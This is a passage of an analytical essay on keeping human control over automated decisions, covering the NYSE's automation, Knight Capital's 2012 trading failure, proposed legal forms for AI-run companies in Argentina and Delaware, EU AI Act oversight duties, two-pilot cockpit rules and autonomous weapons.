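A trade-through happens when one market executes an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. Under a 1978 plan, the exchanges agreed to avoid trade-throughs in the stocks they listed, and the plan treated a specialist's quote the same as a computer's. Suppose the floor offered a stock at $20.00 and an electronic market offered it at $20.01. A broker with an order to buy was supposed to try the floor first and wait for a reply, and the buyer could lose both prices during the wait. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) gives typical response times of 15 seconds for a manual market and 1 second for an automated one.

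The plan therefore shielded the floor from the effects of its main weakness, slowness, by making investors who would have preferred a fast trade at $20.01 put up with some of the delay. By 2005, nearly everyone who commented on the SEC's proposals, including people who wanted price protection, considered the old provisions seriously outdated.

Regulation NMS strengthened price protection and extended it to stocks listed on Nasdaq, but only for quotes that a computer could trade against immediately. To qualify, a market had to allow "no human discretion" in handling an order after it arrived. If a market repeatedly took more than a second to respond, other markets could ignore its quotes. The SEC also excluded manual quotes from the formula for dividing market-data fees, which had brought the markets $393.7 million in 2004.

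The floor lost its protection through open repeal, which the exchange had expected. In February 2004, more than a year before the SEC adopted the new rule, the NYSE had applied to expand automatic trading. It began offering fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006.

### From 79 to 25 percent

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change.

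| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the trading | 79.1 percent (January) | 25.1 percent (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |

Multiplying the exchange's share by total trading volume gives about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. These figures are rough because they combine one month's share with an average over a longer period. They suggest that the exchange's volume fell by only about a tenth, while its rivals' volume rose about tenfold, from 0.4 billion shares a day to 4.4 billion. Most of the fall in the exchange's share was displacement, and it automated the trading it kept.

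The exchange's rivals grew about 67 percent a year relative to it. The corresponding rate was 43 percent in the hypothetical case where AI-run firms needed six years to catch up. Trading could shift this quickly because an electronic market grows by adding computers, and a broker can send the next order elsewhere at almost no cost.

The decline had other causes besides slow human trading. By October 2009 the exchange filled small orders in under a second, yet it had not won the business back. Many of its rivals paid rebates to traders who posted orders for others to trade against. A quarter of the volume in all American stocks was traded in private venues or inside brokerage firms, which didn't display their prices publicly. Regulation NMS may also have scattered trading. Lofchie, in *SEC Proposes to Rescind "Trade-Through" Rule*, quotes the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, who believes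 the regulation encouraged "a proliferation of new trading venues." The specialist scandal probably hurt the floor's reputation too, though nobody can measure its effect from the SEC's figures.

The exchange's owner fared better than its trading floor. It bid for Archipelago, an electronic rival, and Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reports that people cited the new rule as one reason for the bid. By September 2009 the resulting market, NYSE Arca, handled 13.2 percent of all American share trading, almost as much as the 14.7 percent on the original exchange. Investors in a human-directed organization can protect themselves by buying the competitor that is displacing it, so they have little reason to defend how the organization makes decisions.

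### From approving trades to limiting firms

The exchange tried to keep people in charge at the most difficult moments. Finextra's *Nyse receives SEC approval for hybrid market* reports its promise that customers could still choose an auction with "human judgment and accountability." Under the 2006 plan, automatic trading stopped if it would move a stock's price by more than 25 cents or 1 percent, whichever was greater, within 30 seconds. The specialist and the crowd then took over, usually for no more than ten seconds.

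The same plan let specialists trade through their own algorithms. A specialist firm set the parameters in advance, and once its algorithm had sent a message to the exchange's order system, nobody could change or cancel it before it arrived. Specialists now used their judgment when designing the program instead of on each trade.

By 2009 the market was executing about 940 trades in NYSE-listed stocks every second of the trading day, far too many for people to approve. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, instead requires brokers that can send orders directly to a market to control the risks of doing so. The controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. People choose the limits, and software applies them to every order. The broker's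 chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

This arrangement can satisfy the tracking condition for human control, since the software should stop whenever it exceeds a limit that people have set. It is less certain to satisfy the tracing condition, because the chief executive can sign the certificate, and so become responsible, without understanding the trading system. The rule's great advantage over human review is that a software check adds almost nothing to the cost of an order.

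### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large broker, lost control of its order system on August 1, 2012. The SEC found that the system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. When it stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

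Staff at Knight Capital had a chance to prevent the losses. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified an error. The SEC notes that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology staff searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had a risk-monitoring tool, but it was not connected to order entry, so it could not stop orders when the firm passed its capital limits. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* mentions another control that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Either control could probably have stopped the losses much sooner than the staff did.

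Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, Investment Executive reports. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. This was the first case the SEC brought under the Market Access Rule.

Knight's trading loss was 38 times the penalty. Suppose adequate controls would have cost the firm $2 million a year. If the penalty had been the only loss to avoid, the controls would have been worth buying only if they removed a yearly risk of at least one in six. With the trading loss included, removing a risk of one in 236 would have been enough. The private benefit *b* therefore mattered far more in the survival condition than the expected penalty *qF*.

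Yet Knight didn't have these controls, despite strong financial reasons to want them. A firm can underestimate a rare danger or fail to notice that a safeguard is disconnected, and competition corrects such mistakes only after the damage is done. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. If the loss had been much larger, Knight could not have covered all of it, and other firms would have had to absorb part of it.

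### Order records

Answerability had been weak when humans ran the trading floor. The SEC concluded that the exchange failed to monitor its specialists adequately from 1999 through almost all of 2002. The exchange had also failed earlier to police independent floor brokers. Human decision-makers were easy to identify and could explain their decisions, but this did little for answerability when nobody asked them to.

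Part of the remedy was more automation. The exchange installed computer systems to flag questionable trades. The New York Sun's *Fifteen Traders Charged With Improper Trading* reports that the exchange also agreed to spend $20 million on regulatory audits through 2011 and to test electronic surveillance of the floor for 18 months. Under the 2006 plan, specialist firms had to record every message their algorithms generated and have independent auditors review the algorithms each year.

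These records covered only one exchange, but trading was spreading across dozens of venues. In May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and the SEC had no single record it could use to reconstruct what had happened. Two years later it ordered the exchanges to build the consolidated audit trail, a database that follows each order from the broker who receives it to its execution or cancellation.

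The audit trail records which firm sent an order and when, but not why. SEC staff can use it to decide whom to question. An investor who wants to know why a price collapsed has no access to it, so firms are now answerable mainly to the regulator. In February 2025 the SEC also exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors to the audit trail.

### Cancelling trades

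Before 2005, a market that suffered a trade-through could complain and seek compensation from the market responsible. Regulation NMS describes this as slow and costly. It instead requires markets to design their systems to prevent trade-throughs, so there should be fewer violations to dispute.

Exchanges have "clearly erroneous" rules for trades at plainly mistaken prices. A firm can ask an exchange to cancel a trade. Officials then compare the trade's price with a reference price, such as the last one before the error, and cancel the trade if the difference exceeds a set percentage. They do not have to find out why the software made the mistake, so they can decide quickly and at little cost.

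A numerical test also leaves many losses without a remedy. On the day of Knight's failure, the threshold was 30 percent because so many stocks were involved, and trades were cancelled in only six of them. Knight had to honor the rest. An investor who sold at 20 percent below the proper price that morning would have had no claim either. This strictness is justified because the buyer may have resold the shares within seconds, and cancelling one trade can disrupt several others. But the procedure protects confidence in the market more than it protects individual traders.

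### Why the rules held

No competitor could lawfully gain an advantage by refusing these duties. An exchange must register with the SEC and submit its rule changes for approval. The private venues that took some of the NYSE's business have lighter duties, but they must register as brokers and join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's own regulator. A broker that dropped its risk controls to save money would break a federal rule that applies throughout the American market.

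The SEC also had time to set conditions before the NYSE automated its trading floor. It took two years to approve the exchange's plan, received 43 comment letters, and could require records and audits in return for approval. An ordinary company usually doesn't need approval to hand its decisions to AI.

The later rules have also lasted because they work as fast as the trading software. Human approval of each trade had survived while regulation required faster markets to wait for it. The later rules barely slow a well-run firm, and they prevent losses the firm itself would suffer, so brokers have less reason to lobby against them.

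On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing both the trade-through rule and a ban on certain overlapping quotes, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) gives August 17 as the deadline for comments. Katten's *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule* notes that Atkins dissented from the rule more than two decades earlier. Repeal would give brokers more freedom in choosing where to trade, but it would not make anyone wait for a human market again. The proposal would change how orders are routed and leave the Market Access Rule's limits on brokers in place.

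### Differences from AI-run organizations

A share has a public price, so a bad trade is visible almost at once and an exchange can measure the error. A refused loan has no public price to compare it with, so the lender may never learn that the applicant would have repaid. A cap on the number or size of lending decisions would not reveal that the model was treating one district unfairly.

Knight's mistakes also cost Knight money, whereas a lender that wrongly refuses a loan mainly hurts the applicant. Software limits that protect a firm's capital would not help her. She would need limits designed around her own losses, and the lender would have no comparable reason of its own to adopt them.

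People also still directed the trading firms in an important sense. They chose the strategies, set the parameters and decided how much capital to risk, even when they no longer saw individual trades. If an AI-run firm let its systems revise those limits, a rule like the SEC's would have to require that a person set them and that the software be unable to change them.

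## Competition between jurisdictions over AI-run companies

The SEC's limits on trading software cover every broker in the American market. Company law doesn't reach as far, because founders can usually choose which state or country charters their company, wherever its customers live. Governments earn fees and taxes from the companies they attract, so one may gain by dropping a standard that others keep. In 2026, Argentina's government and officials in Delaware both proposed new rules for companies run by AI.

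### The dispute over Delaware

Delaware, a small American state, is the legal home of more than two million companies. Its law governs their directors' duties and shareholders' rights wherever they operate. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on these companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue.

In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the SEC, argued that income from incorporation fees had drawn Delaware into a race for the bottom. Managers choose where to incorporate, so a state that wants their fees writes laws that favor managers over shareholders, and other states copy those laws to avoid losing companies. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

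Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would notice if a state let managers enrich themselves. Shares in that state's companies would sell for less, and the companies would pay more to raise money. Someone could then profit by buying a company cheaply and replacing its managers. Managers would therefore prefer laws that served shareholders, and competition for charters would improve the law.

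Studies of share prices give Cary's argument little support. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere in 12 of the 16 years from 1981 to 1996. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found an advantage only among small companies, and only until 1996. Neither study found that a Delaware charter hurt shareholders.

But Winter's argument covers only harm that investors expect to bear themselves. If investors want a 10 percent return, a charter that lets managers take $1 million a year from the company lowers its value by $10 million, while one that lets the company avoid paying $1 million a year for harm to outsiders raises its value by the same amount. Shareholders have some reason to want human control, since an AI manager could waste their money. They have much less reason to care whether a refused borrower gets an explanation, an appeal or compensation.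 So even if Winter is right about shareholders, states could still compete to weaken protections for everyone else.

### What happened to labor and environmental rules

Strict rules can drive business away. Under the 1970 and 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, counties with air dirtier than the federal limits had to regulate polluting factories more tightly. Michael Greenstone (2002) estimated that, compared with cleaner counties, these counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars) in polluting industries over 15 years. Because the losses are relative, some of the jobs may have moved to the cleaner counties instead of disappearing. The dirtier counties could not relax the rules to attract factories back, because the limits were federal.

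Countries have no such authority above them. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) studied labor standards in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that countries tended to lower their standards when others did. The pattern was stronger in how countries treated workers than in what their laws required, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

Large markets can have the opposite effect. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread because manufacturers wanted to sell there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In her account, a large market exports its rules if its regulators are capable and its standards strict, if the rules cover something that can't easily move away (such as consumers), and if companies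 find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than a different one in each market.

Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) found signs of this in 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labor laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the link with actual labor practices was weaker. Both labor studies rely on correlations, which other influences may partly explain. Together, they suggest that trade improved laws more than working conditions, and that competition did most of its damage to working conditions. If human oversight of AI follows the same pattern, many countries will require it, but far fewer will check that companies comply.

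Bradford's last condition also suggests that supervision of a whole system will spread more readily than review of individual decisions. Suppose a lender receives a million applications a year, a fifth of them from the EU. Having officers review every application, at $6 each, would cost $6 million, while reviewing only the EU ones would cost $1.2 million, so the lender has a strong reason to limit review to the EU. A five-person team that supervises the whole system costs about $480,000 a year wherever the applicants live, so the lender would save little by keeping a second, unsupervised system for everyone else.

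### Argentina's companies bill

On May 29, 2026, the government of Argentina's President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. The bill would let companies do business through AI agents without employing anyone, provided they put "Automated" in their names, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It would also create a legal form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on rules written into software and recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

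Human shareholders would be optional, but people do not disappear entirely. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites legal analyses that find three human roles in the most autonomous form:

- a legal representative, for any act that needs a person's signature
- a promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation
- a compliance officer, wherever rules against money laundering apply

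One analysis adds that directors who set up or oversee an AI system would still have to answer for its actions.

These roles cover far fewer decisions than a working company makes. A representative can sign a contract without understanding the system that negotiated it. The promoter's liability concerns the company's formation, so a customer the company harms three years later may have no claim against the promoter. The compliance officer checks for money laundering, which has little to do with whether the company treats its customers fairly.

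Officials could do little to fill the gaps. According to Marval, the bill bars public registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict the law or add conditions to it. If a registrar noticed that one person was the paid representative of 500 companies, she could not cap the number herself. The bill also lets companies use their bylaws to send corporate disputes to arbitration under foreign law.

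The bill met resistance in the Senate, with objections about responsibility, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, replied that there was no reason to expect AI-run companies to be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). At a hearing on August 11 (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*), the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen said the reform would serve only to free business owners from liability. The head of the government's financial intelligence unit said it would keep and strengthen the safeguards against money laundering.

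Eight days later the government backed down. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) describes this as a radical change, because the original text let AI systems make administrative decisions and did not name a responsible human.

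The effect of the change depends on wording that the government had not yet settled. Bullrich spoke of a "physical, human" control, but she also said that the managing body should include at least one legal entity competent to supervise automated systems. If the law allows that entity to be another company, an owner could set up a second company with almost no money and name it as the responsible party. Victims could sue that company but would recover little or nothing, and the law would still not require a person to be in charge.

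El Día's *Reformar las reformas* reported on August 20 that the bill was still in committee, with more hearings to come, and iProfesional expected no full Senate vote before the second week of September. Congress has since resisted other parts of Milei's program by approving two laws on November 19, one of which restores limits on foreign ownership of land, according to *ARGENTINA* (Sheldon, 2026).

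### A rival bill with a person in charge

A competing proposal, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also recognize automated companies and give them limited liability. But it would require each company to have at least one human compliance officer living in Argentina, who answers for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers.

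If the officer's post stays empty for more than 30 days, limited liability is suspended for obligations that arise during the vacancy. Managers and any shareholders who consented to the vacancy or tolerated it must pay those debts themselves. Investors therefore have a financial reason to make sure the company has an officer, even if no inspector ever visits.

Companies above a certain size or level of risk must insure against harm to others and keep records from which a court or regulator can reconstruct important automated decisions. Consumers and workers keep access to Argentine courts whatever a contract says. The registry may audit up to 5 percent of the companies in the simplified regime each year. If it audited the full 5 percent at random, a company would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one audit in ten years.

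The proposal also competes for business by offering low-risk companies registration within 24 working hours and treating them as registered if officials miss the deadline. A founder who mainly wants speed would get it without giving up human responsibility. The officer is again the weak point, because a company could hire someone with no power over the software. The bill exposes that person to lawsuits but doesn't explicitly require that they be able to stop the system.

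### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan began with a 2025 resolution to develop a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision with some rules lifted. In GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, a member of the state's AI commission called the sandbox a way to use "our small state in a competitive way."

The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent must manage. Each AIC has exactly one owner, called its member, which cannot be another AIC. If the company loses its AI manager, the owner must run the business and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. An AIC cannot engage in banking.

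The owner must put in enough money to keep the company "adequately capitalized." Its assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar securities. As long as the company meets both requirements, the owner isn't liable merely because it served as her instrument. She is still liable if she uses it for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or allows it to do business that she should have known was outside its stated purpose.

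The minimum the Secretary chooses therefore matters. The firm in the earlier example, with its 1 percent yearly risk of a $50 million accident, needed $10 million at stake to make the precaution worthwhile. If the minimum were $250,000 and the firm held only that, its expected liability would be $2,500 a year.

One clause might make the owner pay much more than the minimum. It requires the owner to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this would let the victims of a $50 million accident demand the shortfall from the owner, but another clause frees the owner from the company's debts, and courts would have to reconcile the two. In the sandbox, the owner must also be a business entity. That entity must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but it may have few assets by the time of the accident.

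The draft also addresses the many legal claims that depend on what somebody knew or intended, which are difficult to bring over an AI system's decisions. It presumes that the company knows any information its AI agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. A victim would not have to prove that an employee had the required knowledge or intent.

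The AI manager must document every action in a signed record. The sandbox administrator can inspect the records, and the owner must keep them for at least two years after the test. The public cannot see the information the state obtains. Before dealing with anyone, the company must disclose who owns it, that the state does not endorse it, when the test will end, and where to complain. The administrator can suspend the test immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation, and can order the company dissolved.

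In the sandbox, an AIC may test its service only with other business entities. It could therefore negotiate with a supplier but could not offer loans to individual borrowers. This fits Winter's theory, because a supplier that knows it is dealing with an experimental company can charge more or refuse. People outside the contract have less protection. Applicants must describe the risks to these people, but no court can review the committee's decision to admit a company.

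State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the new company form into ordinary law afterwards if the tests go well. The capital and record requirements are in the chapter that would become permanent. The disclosures, the complaint route, the limit to business customers and the administrator's power to suspend are in the temporary chapter, so legislators would have to act to keep them.

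### The drafts and the four standards

| Standard | Argentina's government bill | Delaware's draft | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Drops the need for human owners and staff. Keeps a human signature for some acts, with a responsible person or entity promised in August | Drops human management. Keeps an owner who chooses the AI manager and must be able to shut it down | Argentina: mainly courts, since registries may not add conditions. Delaware: the sandbox administrator |
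| Answerability | Keeps a legal representative and, in some businesses, a compliance officer | Keeps a signed record of every action and a named human contact, but makes little of this public | Argentina: courts and the authorities against money laundering. Delaware: the administrator |
| Contestability | Lets bylaws replace local courts with arbitration in corporate disputes | Keeps complaints and lawsuits, but adds no right to have a decision changed | Argentina: courts or arbitrators. Delaware: the administrator, the Attorney General and the Court of Chancery, its business court |
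| Outcome accountability | Makes the promoter liable without limit at formation | Requires capital and makes the company liable, but shields most owners | Courts in both |

Both drafts weaken human control the most, and it is the most expensive standard for a company when a person approves each decision. Delaware's draft keeps more of the other standards. A signed record costs a software-run company almost nothing, so it is an easy concession to ask for. Neither draft gives a person harmed by an automated decision a new way to change it.

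### Whether refusal would drive companies offshore

The main argument for new charters is that AI-run businesses will exist anyway. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, predict that unless the United States offers these businesses a carefully designed legal form, they will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. In their view, legally recognizing such companies lets victims sue them and regulators monitor them.

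Both writers have an interest in the outcome. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership that is developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies, and she told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues." Delaware now earns roughly $1,000 a year per company. At that rate, 20,000 AICs would add about 1 percent to the state's income from companies. A small sandbox would bring in very little, so the financial incentive is to make the form permanent.

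Sebastián Heredia Querro, a technology entrepreneur and lawyer, made the same argument to a committee of Argentina's Senate, saying that founders were leaving because the laws of Delaware or Silicon Valley were closer to commercial life. If each jurisdiction cites another, the argument can justify almost any concession without anyone having to show how many companies would leave.

The prediction is partly right. People can already run a business with AI through an ordinary company, as Andon Labs does in San Francisco, and a ban on new charters would not stop them. But because they can use an ordinary company, they also don't need to go offshore. An AIC would add legal certainty about the AI manager's powers, relief from some Delaware rules, and stronger protection for the owner. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive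 to take part.

The draft would probably attract the companies that worry regulators least. An applicant has to give names and addresses, disclose past convictions and lawsuits, deposit capital and open its records. An owner who wants to hide from the courts would not apply, and could stay on anonymous systems even if Delaware passed the law. Legislators could still learn from the sandbox how AI managers behave, but only when those managers work for owners who have agreed to supervision.

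A company can also move its charter without moving its customers. A shop still needs local premises, and a clinic needs a local license. An online lender can incorporate anywhere, but if a borrower stops paying, it depends on the courts in her country. If her country refused to enforce loans from unlicensed lenders, a foreign charter would be of little use to a business that had lent $20,000 to each customer. A business that collects its money in advance and delivers only software can threaten to leave more credibly.

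According to The Next Web, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to Argentina's plan, arguing that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions opens the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his reform to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with tradable shares. Harari answered that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

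The example is weaker than it seems because people directed the Dutch East India Company throughout. Human direction did not protect the inhabitants of Jayakarta, who had no court that could hold the company to account. Harari's argument about deterrence is stronger. A human director can go to prison, and critics of the bill point out that this threat does little to deter an algorithm. Delaware's presumption of intent helps a victim win damages but does not restore the deterrent effect of a director's fear of punishment.

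Milei answered that a defined legal category makes AI-run companies easier to regulate, since officials know what they are dealing with. That is a good argument for registration, but it doesn't explain why registered companies should need fewer responsible people. His own party's retreat in August suggests that it persuaded few senators. Criticism also came from abroad, including an article in The Economist that Milei shared with apparent delight, according to La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026).

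### Rules that follow the customer

A market-access rule binds every company that sells or operates in a territory, wherever the company is chartered. Delaware can exempt an AIC only from Delaware's own rules. If the company makes decisions about people in Colorado or France, those people keep their rights of appeal under local law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this principle to human oversight. It covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Organizations that use such systems must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk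 uses include hiring and judging whether a person is creditworthy.

This is close to the tracking and tracing conditions for human control, and it generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people from biometric data such as their faces, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A five-person supervising team could be enough for a lender to comply.

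For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If a large lender saved €480,000 a year by dismissing its supervisors, a €15 million fine would remove the gain if the chance of detection exceeded 3.2 percent a year. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets, so a company without employees always meets the staff condition. An AI-run lender with €5 million in revenue would risk a fine of at most €150,000, less than the supervisors cost. Regulators can also order a system off the market, which is a much stronger threat to such a firm.

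Foreign charters do not weaken Article 14, but European legislators have delayed it. The duties for high-risk uses such as lending were due to start on August 2, 2026, until an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were postponed because technical standards that companies needed were late and the European Commission wanted to lighten the burden on business.

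The 16-month delay will not change much by itself. Even if AI-run firms caught up in six years, the human-directed share would fall only from 90 to about 85 percent during the delay. Repeated postponements would matter more, because AI-run firms would have more money and customers each time legislators came to decide.

One advantage of a charter does apply in other states, because American states generally let the law of a company's home state decide whether its owners must pay its debts. Colorado could require a Delaware AIC to hear appeals from Colorado residents, but if the AIC could not pay damages, Colorado would normally respect Delaware's limit on the owner's liability. A state could guard against unpaid damages by requiring insurance or a deposit before the company did business there. Competition over charters therefore threatens outcome accountability more directly than it threatens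 rules about how a company must treat its customers.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines have kept a costly form of human control, the two-pilot crew, for decades despite fierce competition. American rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airliners, and EU rules require two on every jet in commercial service that flies on instruments. An airline can't avoid these rules by registering in a more permissive country, because it also needs permission to fly into the countries it serves and because international standards base the minimum crew on the aircraft's approved manual.

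Automation has reduced the number of cockpit crew that airliners are required to carry. Many once carried a flight engineer as a third crew member. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of aircraft, and the engineer's position gradually disappeared. Regulators approved the smaller crew by aircraft type, so a careful airline did not have to compete with a rival that had dropped the engineer without approval.

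Aircraft makers have since proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Suppose a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers carries a third pilot, paid $250 an hour, so that the crew can take turns resting. Removing that pilot would save $3,000, or $10 per passenger. If only one airline did this, it could undercut its rivals on every long route, and most passengers would notice only the lower fare.

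The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might need time after waking to become fully alert. The controls would be unattended whenever the lone pilot used the toilet. The agency then turned to cockpit technology that could make flights with two pilots safer.

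The study did not show that flying with one pilot would cause more crashes, but it didn't have to, because the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a person. When a lender automates its refusals, though, a regulator or an applicant usually has to prove harm after the change. Aviation also differs from lending in that crashes are public, investigators examine them thoroughly, and the pilots share the passengers' danger. Without those conditions, a law that required two loan officers for every refusal would probably add a second signature but little extra care.

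## Human control of force under military rivalry

A state can take people out of its targeting decisions without anyone's permission, whereas an airline that wants to fly with one pilot needs permission from every country it serves. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. Even a small handicap can look intolerable to a state, because a state that loses a war may lose territory or its independence, while a lender that falls behind loses customers. Foreign inspectors also can't examine an army's files the way bank examiners can examine a lender's.

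These differences change the survival condition. The cost *c* of keeping people involved now includes lost battles as well as wages. The penalty *F* comes mostly from other states' responses, such as dropping the same safeguard or withholding support. Secrecy keeps the chance of detection *q* low. The private benefit *b* can still be large, because an army has its own reasons to want weapons that obey orders.

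### The speed argument

The case for removing people is strongest on a warship under attack. A sea-skimming missile comes over the ship's radar horizon about 28 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second it arrives in 93 seconds, and at 900 meters a second in 31. Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each interception. Even ignoring the interceptors' flight time, she can approve nine against the slower missiles and three against the faster ones, so an attacker who fires ten will get at least one through. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first American policy on autonomous weapons, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire on their own under human supervision.

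The argument also applies to attack. If one army's software can find and strike a gun in two minutes and the other army needs ten because an officer must approve, the second army will often strike after the gun has moved. Robert Work, then the American deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete.

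Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, accept that this pressure exists and see it as a reason for arms control. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they argue that a remote operator needs a radio link, which is slow and easy to jam, so each side has a reason to build weapons that work without it. But two automated forces that face each other in a crisis would interact in ways neither side had tested. One might mistake an accident for an attack and return fire before a person had checked. They compare this to the sudden crashes that trading software can cause, although an exchange can cancel trades after a crash, while a missile strike can't be undone.

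Speed matters much less for other targets. An army that wants to destroy a bridge usually loses little by checking for another hour. The argument about speed therefore applies well to missile defense and fights between mobile forces, but only weakly to planned strikes on buildings.

### Weapons that commanders can recall

Commanders also have selfish reasons to keep control. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising its policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that uncertainty about how such weapons will behave gives armed forces a reason to hold back. It is hard to plan around a weapon that might attack its own side or start a war its government didn't want.

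Scharre's evidence includes the American Patriot air-defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and killed three airmen. He stresses that every copy of a program has the same faults. A confused soldier may fire at the wrong vehicle, but the same mistake in a program could lead it to fire at every such vehicle along a front until somebody stops it. He wants people to remain in a position to stop the software, even where it is usually right.

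The 1988 *Vincennes* case supports giving people the power to stop a weapon more than it supports requiring them to approve every shot. In July of that year, the crew of the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but a person approved the shot because the crew, who had a few minutes to decide, believed that it was descending toward them.

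Military self-interest also protects some people better than others. An army has more reason to avoid shooting its own pilots than to avoid mistaken strikes on foreign civilians, unless those strikes would lose it allies or public support. The lender similarly has more reason to avoid bad loans than wrong refusals. A government that expects to lose a war may also accept an unreliable weapon that it would have rejected in peacetime.

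### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

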